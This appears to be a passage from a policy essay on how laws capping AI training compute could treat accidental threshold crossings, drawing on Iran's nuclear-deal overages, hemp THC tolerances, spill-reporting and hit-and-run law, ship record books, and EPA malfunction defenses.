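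The IAEA reacted earlier the second time. Its inspectors measured 130.0 tonnes on October 25, and on November 2 its director general, Yukiya Amano, raised the matter with the head of Iran's atomic energy organization. The stock still reached 130.1 tonnes on November 8, according to the IAEA's report of November 2016. Iran announced a transfer of 5 tonnes the next day and soon added 6 more. On December 6 the IAEA verified that all 11 tonnes had reached their destination abroad. In his *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Amano (2016) told member states that "such situations should be avoided in future". Japan recorded its concern. Rauf's *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran* quotes a US spokesman who stressed that Iran had not tried to hide anything.

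This is roughly how a tolerance margin is supposed to work, although the deal contained no such margin. Inspectors noticed a small excess, the parties talked, and the excess was gone within weeks. Earlier in the year the United States had even helped keep the stock under the limit by buying 32 tonnes of Iranian heavy water for $8.6 million.

It is less clear that the breaches were accidents. Iran's plant had a nominal capacity of 16 tonnes a year, so the excess of 0.9 tonnes was about three weeks of production. A stock that grows this steadily is easy to forecast, and Iran could have exported sooner or paused the plant. In that respect, the stock is much more like a training run's running total of compute than like a nuclear yield.

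Critics thought the agency had been too lenient. FDD's *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran's Heavy Water* (2016) pointed out that inspectors had not yet verified the quantity in the first shipment when the agency reported that the stock was back under the limit. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* argued that the 11 tonnes Iran had sent abroad should still count, for a total of 135.2 tonnes. It accused Iran of at least "pushing the envelope of compliance". The deal's wording made such disputes possible. The Independent reported that the deal estimated Iran's needs at 130 tonnes and required Iran to offer any surplus for export, whereas its limit on enriched uranium was strict.

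In November 2019, after the United States had left the deal, Iran's stock of heavy water reached 131.5 tonnes. This was also a small excess, just over 1% above the limit, and Iran itself reported it to the IAEA. But Press TV's *Iran accumulates slightly more than 130 tonnes of heavy water* (2019) described it as another step in Iran's deliberate retreat from its commitments. So a breach may be deliberate even when it is small and openly reported.

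### Uranium particles at 83.7%

A later episode shows what it takes to check a claim of accident. By 2023 Iran had stopped observing the nuclear deal altogether and was enriching uranium to 60% at an underground plant at Fordow, compared with about 90% for weapons-grade uranium. A separate agreement with the IAEA still required Iran to declare what its plants were doing.

On January 21, 2023, inspectors on an unannounced visit found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges in a way it had not declared. The next day they took samples that contained particles enriched to 83.7%. According to the IAEA's February 2023 report, Iran replied in a letter that "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels may have occurred" when it started the 60% enrichment process or replaced a cylinder of feed material. Daily Maverick (2023) noted that such spikes can be accidental but that this one was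 relatively large.

The agency checked Iran's explanation. It sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the plant's product since November and found nothing above 60%. It also obtained Iran's operating data and compared them with its own measurements. According to the IAEA's report of May 2023, the agency concluded on March 30 that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. It stopped pursuing the matter without confirming the explanation.

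The inquiry lasted 67 days from the first sample. A month before it ended, Israel's foreign minister was already calling for renewed UN sanctions and "a credible military option" (Liechtenstein, 2023, *U.N. report*, Associated Press).

A developer that claims it crossed the threshold by accident could supply similar evidence. Its training logs are comparable to Iran's operating data, and its checkpoints, like the product cylinder, show what the run produced. Iran's claim was harder to believe because Iran had changed the plant without declaring the change. The IAEA treated the undeclared change as a breach and increased its inspections, regardless of what had caused the particles. A compute law could likewise refuse the margin to a developer that changed a run without telling the authority.

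### Hemp that tests too high

US farm law includes a numerical tolerance for hemp crops that exceed a legal limit. Hemp and marijuana are the same plant species, and the law distinguishes them by their concentration of THC, the main intoxicating compound. Hemp may contain up to 0.3% THC by dry weight. The concentration depends on the seed, the weather and the harvest date, so even a careful farmer can grow a crop that exceeds the limit.

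The Department of Agriculture's 2021 hemp rule deals separately with errors by the laboratory and errors by the farmer. The laboratory must report its measurement uncertainty, and a crop passes if the range this gives includes 0.3%. A reading of 0.35% with an uncertainty of 0.06 points passes, because the true value could be as low as 0.29%.

A farmer whose crop fails the test must destroy or remediate it, however careful the farmer was. Remediation can mean removing the flowers, or shredding whole plants and testing the mixture again. But a farmer who made reasonable efforts to grow hemp commits no negligent violation if the crop is at or below 1%. Above that, the farmer may have to follow a correction plan, and three negligent violations in five years bring a five-year ban from growing hemp.

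The department first proposed a negligence threshold of 0.5%, then raised it to 1% after farmers objected. In November 2025 Congress passed a narrower definition of hemp, aimed mainly at intoxicating products and due to take effect a year later. It kept the 0.3% limit for the plant and left the 1% negligence threshold unchanged.

Under the hemp rule, a farmer whose plants reach 0.8% THC escapes blame but still cannot sell them as they are, so farmers do not profit from aiming for 0.8%.

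### A 5% margin on the three cases

Suppose a law prohibits training above 10²⁶ FLOP without permission but tolerates an unintended excess of up to 5%, for a limit of 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total.

| Case | Excess | Within 5%? | Unintended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (extended run) | 8% | No | No |
| B (later training) | 5% | Exactly on the edge | Only if the developer had a wrong figure for the earlier training |
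| C (higher utilization) | 7.7% | No | Only until the developer measured its utilization |

The developer in case C crosses the threshold on day 93 and leaves the band on day 98. If it had noticed and stopped within four days, the margin would have covered the crossing. Four days seems about right for a company that checks its total once or twice a week, though one that checks daily wouldn't need the margin.

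In case A the band ends at 43.75 trillion tokens. If the developer had extended its run to 43.5 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion, it would have exceeded the threshold by only 4.4%. The extension would have been just as deliberate, but a margin without a test of intent would have excused it.

Case B is exactly at the limit of the margin, so the law would have to specify whether 5% is inside or outside, and even a slight change in what counts could decide the outcome. The margin is most useful when a second company does the later training and relies on a wrong figure from the first. An affirmative defense would require the second company to prove that it couldn't have caught the error, while the margin would require only an honest estimate and a prompt report.

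A 5% margin is also far smaller than the 30% error that the European Commission accepts in an estimate. If a developer reports 1.03 × 10²⁶ with a possible error of 30%, the authority can't tell whether the run is below the threshold, within the margin or well above it. The seismologists had the same problem. Following the hemp rule, a regulator could set an official counting method with a stated uncertainty, then add a separate margin for the developer's own mistakes.

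A fixed percentage band also covers less compute at a lower threshold. Under the MIRI draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, the 30,000 chips of case C would pass through a 5% band in about 67 minutes.

### Whether the margin becomes the new limit

Opponents argue that developers will treat the top of the tolerance band as the real threshold. A company that knows it can reach 1.05 × 10²⁶ without a penalty will plan to use that much, so its honest errors will take it above the band. Its lawyers will then ask for a further margin. Iran's critics saw this pattern in the country's stock of heavy water, which stayed close to the 130-tonne limit through the autumn of 2016 and exceeded it after a warning.

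Supporters can answer with three conditions. The first is that the excess must be unintended. To test this, the authority could require every developer to file an estimate below 10²⁶ before training and to report any change of plan. A developer that planned for 1.05 × 10²⁶ would have to file a false estimate, and lying to a regulator is riskier than overshooting. But this condition requires some of the inquiry into intent that a margin is meant to avoid. The superpowers avoided such an inquiry in their companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions by counting any explosion at a declared weapons site as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere as a peaceful one. A filed estimate would be a similarly crude but checkable substitute for judging the developer's intent.

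The law can also cap the number of breaches. The test ban's allowance of one or two a year suited governments that tested many weapons annually. A company might finish only one or two runs near the threshold in a year, so the same allowance could cover all of them. Tolerating one crossing in three years would limit a company more effectively.

Finally, each breach should lead to a consultation, even if nobody suspects bad faith. The developer would bring its logs, explain the error and show how it will avoid another. This is a small burden for an honest company, and it gives the authority a record, so that it can treat a third "accident" with the same cause more suspiciously than the first.

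These conditions discourage abuse but leave the developer with a slightly larger model than the law allows. The hemp rule's approach is stronger because a developer that must go back to its last checkpoint below the threshold, or lock away the later ones until it has permission, gains nothing by using the band. The margin then protects the developer from punishment and accusations of cheating, and the objection is much weaker. The authority could still let the developer keep a model that is 1% over the threshold if tests show no cause for concern.

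### The company's breach or the state's

In the test ban treaty and the Iran deal, the government that made the promise also ran the tests or the plants. But private companies conduct most large training runs, so under a treaty like MIRI's, which binds governments, someone has to decide who is in breach when a run slightly exceeds the threshold.

If the allowance belongs to the country, one company's accident can use up the allowance that another company needs. Suppose 50 runs a year in one country end near the limit, each with a 2% chance of a small accidental crossing. That averages one crossing a year, but there is about an 8% chance of three or more, which would exceed an allowance of two. The third company may have been as careful as the first, yet its crossing would put the whole country in violation. If the allowance belongs to each company instead, the number of tolerated crossings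 grows with the number of companies, and a government that wanted more could encourage companies to split up.

It seems better to separate the company's responsibility from the government's. The company would answer to its own government for the overshoot under national law, and the government would answer to the other parties for whether it then halted the run, reported it and shared the evidence. The government would be in breach if it knew of the overshoot and let training continue, or if it had quietly encouraged the overshoot.

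A government could also keep most small accidental crossings from breaching the treaty by setting its domestic limit below the treaty's. If the treaty prohibits runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and national law sets the limit at 9.5 × 10²⁵, a company that overshoots the national limit by 5% ends at 9.98 × 10²⁵. The company has to explain the overshoot to its own government, but its country has still complied with the treaty. In exchange, companies give up 5% of the compute the treaty would allow.

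## The case for punishing only the failure to stop and report

A developer may cross a compute threshold without anyone being at fault, but once it knows, it chooses whether to keep training and whether to report the crossing. A law could leave the crossing itself unpunished and penalize only a developer that learns of it and keeps training without reporting it. The authority would not have to decide whether better care would have prevented the crossing, as it must under an affirmative defense, or how large an overshoot to forgive. It would also learn early of runs it could not easily have discovered itself.

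US law already works partly this way for car accidents, chemical spills and pollution from ships.

### Leaving the scene of an accident

In April 2012 Dennis Martinez's pickup truck collided with a 12-year-old boy on a scooter in California. Martinez stopped to check on the boy, waited until he saw him loaded into an ambulance, and drove away. He had no license and was afraid that he had violated his probation by driving. He pleaded guilty to hit-and-run and received three years in prison. The trial court also ordered him to pay $425,654.63 for the boy's intensive care, but the Supreme Court of California rejected that order in *People v. Martinez* (2017). The boy's injuries came from the collision, which was not the crime, so Martinez could owe restitution only for harm that his leaving had caused or made worse.

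California's hit-and-run statute, Vehicle Code section 20001, applies to any driver involved in an accident that injures or kills someone else. The driver must stop immediately, give identification, help the injured and report the accident if no police officer is there. The statute punishes failing to perform these duties, not causing the accident, so a driver who leaves commits the crime even if the victim was at fault. A careless driver who stays can still be sued over the collision.

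The driver must also have known that someone was injured, or that the accident was of a kind that would probably injure someone. The Supreme Court of California held this in *People v. Holford* (1965), where a driver sideswiped a car, which crossed the center line and hit a pickup truck head-on. The court did not require knowledge of an actual injury, because drivers who flee give up the chance to find out and so seldom know for certain that they have hurt someone.

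### Failing to report a spill

Section 311(b)(5) of the Clean Water Act (*Oil and hazardous substance liability* in the U.S. Code) requires the person in charge of a ship or plant to notify the federal government immediately on learning of a harmful discharge of oil or other hazardous substances. Failing to do so is punishable by up to five years in prison, longer than the three-year maximum the EPA lists for a first offense of knowingly causing a discharge.

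The 1980 Superfund law on hazardous waste is closer to a compute rule because its reporting duty starts at a numerical threshold. Section 103, in the U.S. Code's *Designation of additional hazardous substances and establishment of reportable released quantities*, requires immediate notice when a release reaches the substance's "reportable quantity", which is one pound unless another figure applies. Anyone who fails to give notice, or gives notice they know to be misleading, faces up to three years in prison, or five for a repeat offense.

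Juries can treat failing to report a spill separately from causing it. David Carr, a maintenance foreman at an Army base in New York, sent workers to dump old cans of paint in a pond. They told him that the cans were leaking and that they thought the dumping was illegal. About two weeks later, he had one of them cover the cans with earth. Prosecutors brought 43 counts against him, most of them over the dumping, and the jury acquitted him of all but the two for failing to report it. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld those convictions in *United States v. Carr* (1989), explaining that prompt notice lets the government act before a hazardous release spreads.

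A model that has crossed a compute threshold does not spread the way paint spilled into a pond does, so there is less reason to require notice within minutes. But the amount of compute above the threshold grows until training stops.

### False records on ships

Water collects in the bottom of a cargo ship and mixes with oil from the engine room. An international treaty, MARPOL, requires the crew to filter this water before discharging it at sea or to deliver it to a facility in port. The crew must log every transfer and discharge, including accidental discharges above the legal limit, in an Oil Record Book.

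In 2022 Denys Korotkiy, chief engineer of the Liberian-registered *MV Donald*, had the crew dump oily water in the open ocean on the way to San Diego. The United States could not prosecute him for the dumping, because an international treaty on ship pollution lets it punish only violations in its own ports and waters. Prosecutors instead charged him over the false record book that the ship carried into port. The Ninth Circuit let that charge stand in *United States v. Korotkiy* (2024), as four other appeals courts had done in similar cases. One judge dissented, arguing that the duty to "maintain" the book meant only a duty to preserve it.

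A knowing violation is a class D felony under the U.S. Code's *Penalties for violations*, punishable by up to six years in prison. Companies pay fines. In September 2026, a ship manager and a shipowner had to pay a combined $1.75 million after pleading guilty to concealing discharges, as Schuler (2026) reported in *MSC Shipmanagement Fined $1.75 Million Over Illegal Oily Waste Discharges*.

Record-keeping offenses could help a government whose companies train abroad. It may have no power over a run in another country, but it could require an accurate compute record when the developer brings the model to the domestic market, and prosecute the developer for a false one.

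| Law | What triggers the duty | What the accused must know | Deadline | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California hit-and-run | An accident that injures or kills someone else | That there was an accident, and that it hurt someone or probably did | Immediately | 4 years, if the victim dies or suffers permanent serious injury |
| Clean Water Act, section 311(b)(5) | A harmful discharge of oil or a hazardous substance | That the discharge occurred | Immediately on learning of it | 5 years |
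| Superfund law, section 103 | A release of at least the reportable quantity | That the release occurred, and perhaps its size | Immediately on learning of it | 3 years, or 5 for a repeat offense |
| Oil record book rules | Any transfer or discharge of oily water | That the book is false or incomplete | Entry without delay, and an accurate book on entering US waters | 6 years |

The four-year term for hit-and-run comes from *People v. Harbert*, another California case.

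### The person in charge

The spill laws put the duty to report on the "person in charge" but do not define the term. In *Carr*, the Second Circuit read it to include even a low-ranking supervisor who is in a position to detect, prevent and stop a release, but not every employee who knows about one. In a training run, the term would cover the engineer who leads the run, sees the compute total and can halt the job, as well as the executives who can order a halt. A junior engineer who can only see the total would not have the duty.

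A loose definition of who holds the duty can also let the person at fault escape conviction. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Fafalios* (2016), a ship's chief engineer had ordered the crew to pump oily water overboard and kept the discharge out of the record book. The court ordered his acquittal on the record-book charge because the regulation made the ship's master, not the engineer, responsible for maintaining the book. He did not appeal his convictions for obstruction and witness tampering. Prosecutors can still reach chief engineers by charging them with aiding and abetting, as they did with Korotkiy.

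A compute law could avoid this argument by requiring the developer to name, before any large run, one person with the authority to halt it and a deputy for when that person is away. The company should have the duty too, because otherwise it could appoint someone junior to take the blame. An executive who tells the named person to keep quiet should be as guilty as that person. *Holford* took this approach to a passenger who knew what kind of accident had happened and urged the driver not to stop.

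### Knowing the count and knowing the threshold

A developer could claim not to have known the law's threshold, or not to have known its own compute total. US courts give little weight to the first claim. Harris Goldman, part owner of a plant that treated railroad ties, emptied a tanker car of creosote waste onto the ground and threatened to fire his staff if anyone reported it. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the release violated the Superfund law. The Second Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Laughlin* (1993), holding that they only had to prove he was aware of what he was doing. By the same reasoning, prosecutors would not have to prove that a developer knew the law set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

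Prosecutors should have to prove that the developer knew how much compute the run had used. The authorities are not entirely clear on this point. In *Laughlin*, a case about creosote, the jury instructions listed the quantity and the defendant's knowledge of the release as separate elements. In an asbestos case reported in the Environmental Law Reporter (1991), the judge told jurors that the defendant must have known of a release of more than one pound, the reportable quantity. The asbestos instruction is the better model for compute. Anyone who pours creosote on the ground has reason to suspect a problem whatever the amount, but training a model is lawful and ordinary until the total passes the threshold, so a developer who does not know the total has no reason to stop.

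The accused cannot know the exact total, because compute estimates have errors. A standard like the one in *Holford* would work. It would require that the accused knew the total was above the threshold by the official method, or knew facts that made this obvious. For example, an engineer who knows that a model has 400 billion active parameters and has trained on 42 trillion tokens can calculate the total of 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP with simple multiplication.

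Prosecutors could also rely on willful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of a fact that one suspects. In *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil Co.*, a hazardous-waste case, an appeals court accepted that willful blindness may establish knowledge, but refused to infer knowledge merely from a person's official responsibilities. The head of a company would therefore not be guilty just because she was responsible for supervising the run.

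### The contents of the notice

A company can formally comply with a reporting duty and still tell the authority almost nothing. Summit Midstream ran a pipeline in North Dakota that carried salty, oily wastewater from oil wells. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Factual Statement* (2021), which Summit agreed was accurate, describes what the company reported after the pipe burst.

Summit confirmed the leak on the afternoon of January 6, 2015, and called the federal spill line at 4:38 the next afternoon. Its caller reported an unknown quantity of saltwater and suggested that the incident had happened at 7:00 that morning. But pressure in the pipe had dropped from above 500 pounds per square inch to below 100 on the previous August 17. On January 9 a vice president worked out from the company's data that the leak had started on that August date and had released more than 700,000 barrels.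 He sent his figures to the chief executive the next day. On January 21 the company told the government that the volume was "potentially 70,000 barrels" and did not mention that this figure covered only two weeks of readings.

Summit pleaded guilty to negligently causing the spill and to knowingly failing to report it immediately. The second charge covered both the delay and the missing information. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Pipeline Company Sentenced for Largest-Ever Inland Oil Spill* reports a criminal fine of $15 million.

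A compute notice should therefore include more than the fact that a run has crossed. The developer should state:

- the estimated total, how it calculated the figure, and which stages of training the figure covers;
- when the run crossed the threshold and when the developer found out;
- whether training has stopped;
- which checkpoints contain training from above the threshold, where they are, and who has used them;
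- the cause, if the developer knows it.

Some of these facts take time to establish, so the law could require a first notice within 24 hours with whatever the developer knows, then a correction whenever the developer learns that an earlier figure was wrong. Knowingly leaving a wrong figure in place should count as failing to report, as it did for Summit. A compute authority would receive very few notices, compared with the more than 25,000 a year that the federal spill line receives, so it could read each one closely and ask questions.

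### When the duty to stop begins

The spill-reporting sections require only a notice, because other parts of the law already prohibit the discharge. Hit-and-run law and a US federal regulation on nuclear reactors require both stopping and reporting. If a reactor exceeds one of its safety limits, which protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material, the operator must shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and record the cause. The operator may not restart the reactor without the Commission's permission.

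The duty to stop should begin when the person in charge of a training run learns that its total compute is above the threshold, with enough time allowed to save the model properly. If that person learns earlier that the run will cross the threshold, the developer may keep training up to that point but must stop there.

The duty to stop is harder to define when a developer only suspects that it has crossed the threshold. On October 14, 2014, a Summit engineer who had heard about the low pressure replied that the company might want to consider shutting down, but the company kept pumping for another twelve weeks. A law that required a halt only when the developer was certain would encourage the same behavior, while requiring a halt on any doubt would stop every run within measurement error of the threshold. A workable compromise is to give the developer a day to recalculate by the official method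 once it has a specific reason to doubt its count, such as two conflicting logs. If it cannot show by then that it is below the threshold, it must pause. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a day's pause would cost the developer in case C about $1.4 million in idle chips.

Under the AI Act, which lets a developer continue after notifying the Commission, a duty to stop would have no purpose.

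### Applying the offense to the three cases

In case A, the extended run, the developer knows when it crosses the threshold. If it stops and reports then, it has committed no offense, although it chose to train that far. If it keeps training to 45 trillion tokens without telling anyone, it is guilty, and its approval of the extension is the main evidence.

In case B, where later training pushes the total over the threshold, a company that did all the training itself knows the earlier total and must stop at the threshold. If a second company did the later training and relied on a figure from the first company that was too low, it doesn't know that it has crossed and commits no offense. Its duty begins when it learns the true figure. If training ended before then, even months earlier, the company has no run to stop but must still report and set the model aside.

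Case B is harder when the crossing depends on an unclear counting rule. The developer knows exactly how much compute it used to generate text for the model's own training, and its only mistake is thinking that this compute does not count. Under *Laughlin*, that is ignorance of the law, which is no excuse. But the developer can easily avoid liability by pausing, sending a notice that gives both totals, and asking which one is right. It would not have that option under a strict rule.

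In case C, where the chips do more work than planned, a developer that measures its utilization knows when the run will cross the threshold, and it breaks the law if it continues past that point without reporting. A developer that never measured has no actual knowledge of the crossing, so it commits no offense unless prosecutors can prove willful blindness.

### The objection that the first crossing is free

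Under a pure stop-and-report law, a developer could plan to end at 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, train to that point, and claim to have just noticed the crossing. Even a developer that admitted everything, like the one that stops on time in case A, would face no penalty for planning to cross the threshold. If it could also keep the model, the threshold would not constrain any developer willing to send a notice.

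Hit-and-run law does not have this problem because it is only one part of traffic law. A driver who deliberately rams a cyclist and then waits for the police has committed assault, though not hit-and-run. The equivalent for compute is a license requirement for planned crossings. Any developer whose plan exceeds the threshold, either at the start or after a revision, would need permission first, and deliberately crossing without it would be an offense in itself.

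The license requirement would apply in case A on the day the developer approved the extension, in case B when the developer set a reinforcement learning budget above 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and in case C once the team knew its real utilization and kept the 100-day schedule. The stop-and-report offense would then mainly concern developers that had a faulty meter or a wrong figure from someone else, and those whose intentions the authority could not prove.

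A civil charge for the excess compute would remove the remaining profit. The Clean Water Act makes failing to report a spill a crime, but it also allows administrative penalties of up to $125,000 for the discharge itself, and courts can approve much larger penalties. Summit and a related company paid a civil penalty of $20 million on top of the criminal fine.

For training runs, the charge could be twice the cost of the excess compute. In case C, the seven days above the threshold cost about $10 million in chip time, so the developer would owe about $20 million. If it had stopped within an hour of crossing, it would owe about $120,000. A developer that reported promptly would pay little, though even a small charge gives it some reason not to report.

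With these additions, the law punishes deliberate crossings as well as failure to report, and requires payment for accidental crossings. This brings it close to the version of strict liability that reserves prison for people at fault. It still differs in how it ranks the penalties. Failure to report an accidental crossing would bring the heaviest punishment and the crossing itself the lightest, much as the maximum sentence for hiding an oil spill exceeds the one for negligently causing it.

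### The objection that the law rewards not measuring

If the duty to stop and report begins only when a developer knows it has crossed the threshold, the developer has a reason to avoid finding out. Such a duty can also begin long after the event that triggers it. Summit's pipe leaked for 143 days, but the charge of failing to report covered only the period from January 6, when Summit confirmed the leak. For the months before that, the government had to rely on a separate negligence charge.

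Summit was partly to blame for its own ignorance. Pipeline companies commonly meter what enters a pipe and what leaves it, and a difference between the two reveals a leak. Summit started pumping with only the inlet meters it used for billing. It bought outlet meters in August, installed them in September, connected the power on December 24 and first looked at the readings on January 1. The pipeline took in 67,007 barrels over the ten days from December 25, and 9,177 came out.

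The remedy is a separate duty to monitor, which applies whether or not the run ever crosses the threshold. In its guidelines, the European Commission already expects developers that start below the threshold to keep a running total. A law with a duty to stop would need stricter monitoring, with a daily count by the official method and a regular check against a second source. Comparing tokens processed with chip time can reveal errors in the count, much as comparing inlet and outlet meters can reveal a pipeline leak, though less precisely.

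The penalty for failing to count compute has to be high enough that companies don't benefit from ignorance. If failing to report could bring five years in prison and a missing log only a small fine, a company near the threshold would be better off losing the log. The ship-pollution rules address this by making it a felony to knowingly keep a false or incomplete record, even when the government cannot prosecute the discharge. Gaps in a record can also be evidence. The *MV Donald* had logged transfers averaging 5.8 gallons of oily water a day for more than two years, then none for two months while its alarms showed the water rising. A training log with no entries for a week in which 30,000 chips were drawing full power would have a similar gap.

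A developer that failed to count its compute, without meaning to hide anything, should not face prison. It could instead lose any affirmative defense or tolerance margin and owe the full civil charge however the crossing happened. Similarly, under another part of section 103, people who knowingly failed to tell the EPA about an old hazardous-waste site lost their defenses to liability for the site and any cap on what they owed.

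## Whether excuses weaken limits, judged by the EPA's withdrawal of its defenses

Opponents of affirmative defenses and tolerance margins fear that a law that excuses some violations will end up excusing most of them, because companies learn to describe their violations in the terms of the excuse. US air law, which has excused many breakdowns at factories and power plants since the 1970s, offers some evidence. The dispute is about emissions during startup, shutdown and malfunction, when a plant often releases more than its permit allows. Since 2008, courts have struck down some of the excuses, and the EPA has repealed others and had to restore one.

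The EPA's orders and repeals changed only air rules, and the upset defense for water permits stayed in place throughout.

### What the states excused

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets national air-quality standards, and each state writes a plan for meeting them and submits it to the EPA for approval. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Committee of the Florida Electric Power Coordinating Group, Inc. v. EPA* (2024), the EPA was less than a month old when Congress gave it four months to review each of the first plans. The agency later admitted that it had paid too little attention to the excuses in those plans. In 2015 it ordered states to remove five kinds of excuse, and the court ruled on that order in the 2024 case.

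| Excuse | How it works | Example | The court's ruling on the EPA's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic exemption | The limit does not apply during a startup, shutdown or malfunction | Delaware's smoke limit | Overturned |
| Director's discretion | A state official may decide that excess emissions were not a violation | Several states | Overturned |
| Bar on enforcement | A state official may excuse a violation and so block lawsuits by the EPA or citizens | Tennessee, on one reading of its rules | Upheld |
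| Complete defense | An operator that proves certain facts is not liable | Arkansas | Overturned |
| Defense to some remedies | An operator that proves certain facts pays no penalty, but a court can still order it to act | Arizona | Upheld |

Suppose a storm cuts power to a plant's pollution controls, and the plant emits twice its limit for six hours. Under an automatic exemption, the limit does not apply during those hours, so the plant has nothing to justify. Under a complete defense, the plant has broken its limit and is liable unless it proves that it was running properly and could not have prevented the excess. Under a defense like Arizona's, a plant that proves its case pays no fine, but a court can still order it to install backup power.

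The emergency defense in the federal rules for air permits is a complete defense. The EPA created it in 1992 for permits issued by states and extended it to federal permits in 1996.

### The rulings of 2008 and 2014

In the first major ruling, *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2008), the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA could not exempt plants from its standards for hazardous air pollutants during startups, shutdowns and malfunctions. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set "emission standards" for these pollutants and defines such a standard as one that limits emissions "on a continuous basis". The court reasoned that a standard is not continuous if it lapses whenever a plant breaks down.

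The EPA then tried a narrower excuse in a rule for cement plants. The limits would apply at all times, but an operator that proved a malfunction was unavoidable would owe no civil penalty. Environmental groups challenged this in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Res. Def. Council v. Envtl. Prot. Agency & Gina Mccarthy* (2014), a different case from the 1988 *NRDC v. EPA* on water permits. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters and lets courts impose "any appropriate civil penalties". The court concluded that Congress had left the choice of penalty to judges, and that the EPA could not make that choice in advance. A judge could presumably still impose a light penalty on a blameless operator.

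### The 2015 order to the states

In 2011 the Sierra Club asked the EPA to act against excuses in 39 state plans. The EPA first proposed to let states keep defenses against penalties for malfunctions, but dropped the proposal after the 2014 ruling. In June 2015 it ordered 35 states and the District of Columbia, often counted together as 36 states, to revise their plans.

The EPA gave two main reasons. First, exemptions and director's discretion made limits discontinuous, as in the 2008 case. Second, bars on enforcement and affirmative defenses interfered with the power Congress gave the EPA, citizens and the courts to enforce the Act. Industry replied that the limits were continuous enough because many plans also imposed a general duty to minimize emissions at all times. The EPA did not accept that a general duty could replace the limit.

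The EPA did not base its order on evidence that the excuses had made the air dirtier. The court later agreed that the agency did not need such evidence, because an excuse that conflicts with the Act is unlawful whatever its effects.

Over the next eight years, EPA policy changed with each administration. In 2017 the agency asked the court to postpone the case, and it later withdrew its orders to Texas, Iowa and North Carolina. According to *Excess emissions*, a review of the research and policy by Hollingsworth, Konisky and Zirogiannis (2022), the EPA issued a memorandum in October 2020 that again allowed exemptions. The next administration withdrew it in 2021 and told 12 states in January 2022 to bring their plans into line. In July 2023 the EPA repealed the federal emergency defense.

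### Why the court overturned much of the order

In March 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's general power to order such revisions but overturned this order for exemptions, director's discretion and complete defenses. The court relied on the Clean Air Act's requirement that a state plan include emission limitations "as may be necessary or appropriate" to meet the Act's requirements. Under that wording, a state could use a restriction that pauses during startups if its plan still achieved clean enough air. The EPA had assumed that every restriction had to be continuous, without finding that this was necessary or appropriate anywhere. The 2008 ruling did not help the agency because the provision in that case contained no such phrase.

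Following its 2014 ruling, the court upheld the order as it applied to defenses that only limit remedies. States may decide whom to regulate and how strictly, but they cannot take away remedies that Congress authorized federal courts to grant.

Judge Pillard, dissenting in part, called the exemptions loopholes and argued that plants could often reduce these emissions but had little reason to spend money doing so. One facility in Georgia had exceeded its limits thousands of times in four years, more than once a day on average. Pillard also pointed out that states often fail to track exempt emissions accurately, which makes the damage hard to measure.

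The majority replied that if exemptions did stop states from meeting the air standards, the EPA could make that finding and order changes on that basis. The EPA had not made that finding, and the court left the question open.

### A defense to liability and a limit on remedies

Trade associations whose members hold air permits had meanwhile challenged the 2023 repeal of the emergency defense, and they won on September 5, 2025. In *SSM Litigation Group v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Rao (2025) rejected both of the EPA's reasons for the repeal.

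The EPA's main reason was that the defense took decisions about penalties away from judges, as the cement rule had. Rao explained that a complete defense does not do this, because a court decides whether the defendant is liable before it chooses a remedy. If a complete defense succeeds, the defendant is not liable and there is no penalty to choose. The cement rule applied after the court had found a violation, and it prevented the judge from imposing a penalty that Congress had authorized. By the time of the decision, the EPA had conceded that the 2024 ruling defeated this argument.

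The EPA also argued that the defense was really an exemption and so kept the limits from applying continuously. Rao replied that an exemption lifts the limit in advance, while a defense leaves it in force. An operator needs a defense only because it has exceeded a limit that applied to it, so the limit applies continuously even when the operator escapes liability.

This fits a little awkwardly with the 2024 opinion, which called complete defenses "functionally exemptions". Rao answered that the earlier court used those words only to explain why such defenses do not restrict remedies. The distinction is sound as law, but its effect on a plant's behavior depends on how hard the defense is to prove. If a manager expects the regulator to accept any explanation for a broken valve, a defense gives the manager no more reason to replace it than an exemption would.

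Oddly, the two rulings together allow the EPA to excuse an operator completely but not to create a narrower excuse that removes only the penalty.

The EPA had argued only that the defense was illegal, so the court did not consider whether it was a bad idea. The agency could presumably try again to repeal it, this time with evidence that the defense increases pollution. None of the four rulings depended on whether excuses increase pollution.

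### What the EPA and the states have done since

The court refused to rehear the case on January 2, 2026, and its ruling took effect ten days later. On June 1 the EPA put the old text of the emergency defense back into its rules. It did not ask for public comment, saying the court had left it no choice. States no longer have to follow the 2023 rule's requirement to remove the defense from their permit programs and existing permits.

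The EPA restored the defense willingly after its loss. In its press release, the EPA (2026) argued that even well-run facilities have unavoidable accidents and that the repeal had punished companies acting in good faith. It still encouraged them to invest in maintenance and prevention. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Restores Emergency Related Affirmative Defense for Exceeding Emissions Limits* argues instead that restoring the defense gives plants less incentive to control their emissions.

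*D.C. Circuit Largely Vacates EPA State Implementation Plan Call*, by the law firm Sidley, reported that states were at different stages of carrying out the 2015 order when the 2024 ruling came out. Sidley expected some states to allow exemptions or defenses in their own plans and others to remove them even where the Act permits them.

### The excess emissions of Texas

The best evidence on how plants behave under an excuse comes from Texas, one of very few states that publish data researchers can use. Its plan offered a defense against penalties for unplanned events, and the Fifth Circuit upheld that defense in *Luminant v. EPA* (2013). Texas also requires a facility to report any large excess emissions within 24 hours and to file a final report within two weeks, and the state puts these reports online.

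In *Understanding Excess Emissions from Industrial Facilities*, Zirogiannis, Hollingsworth and Konisky (2018) used the state's records for 2004 to 2015 to compare excess emissions, including those from scheduled maintenance, with the routine emissions that permits allow.

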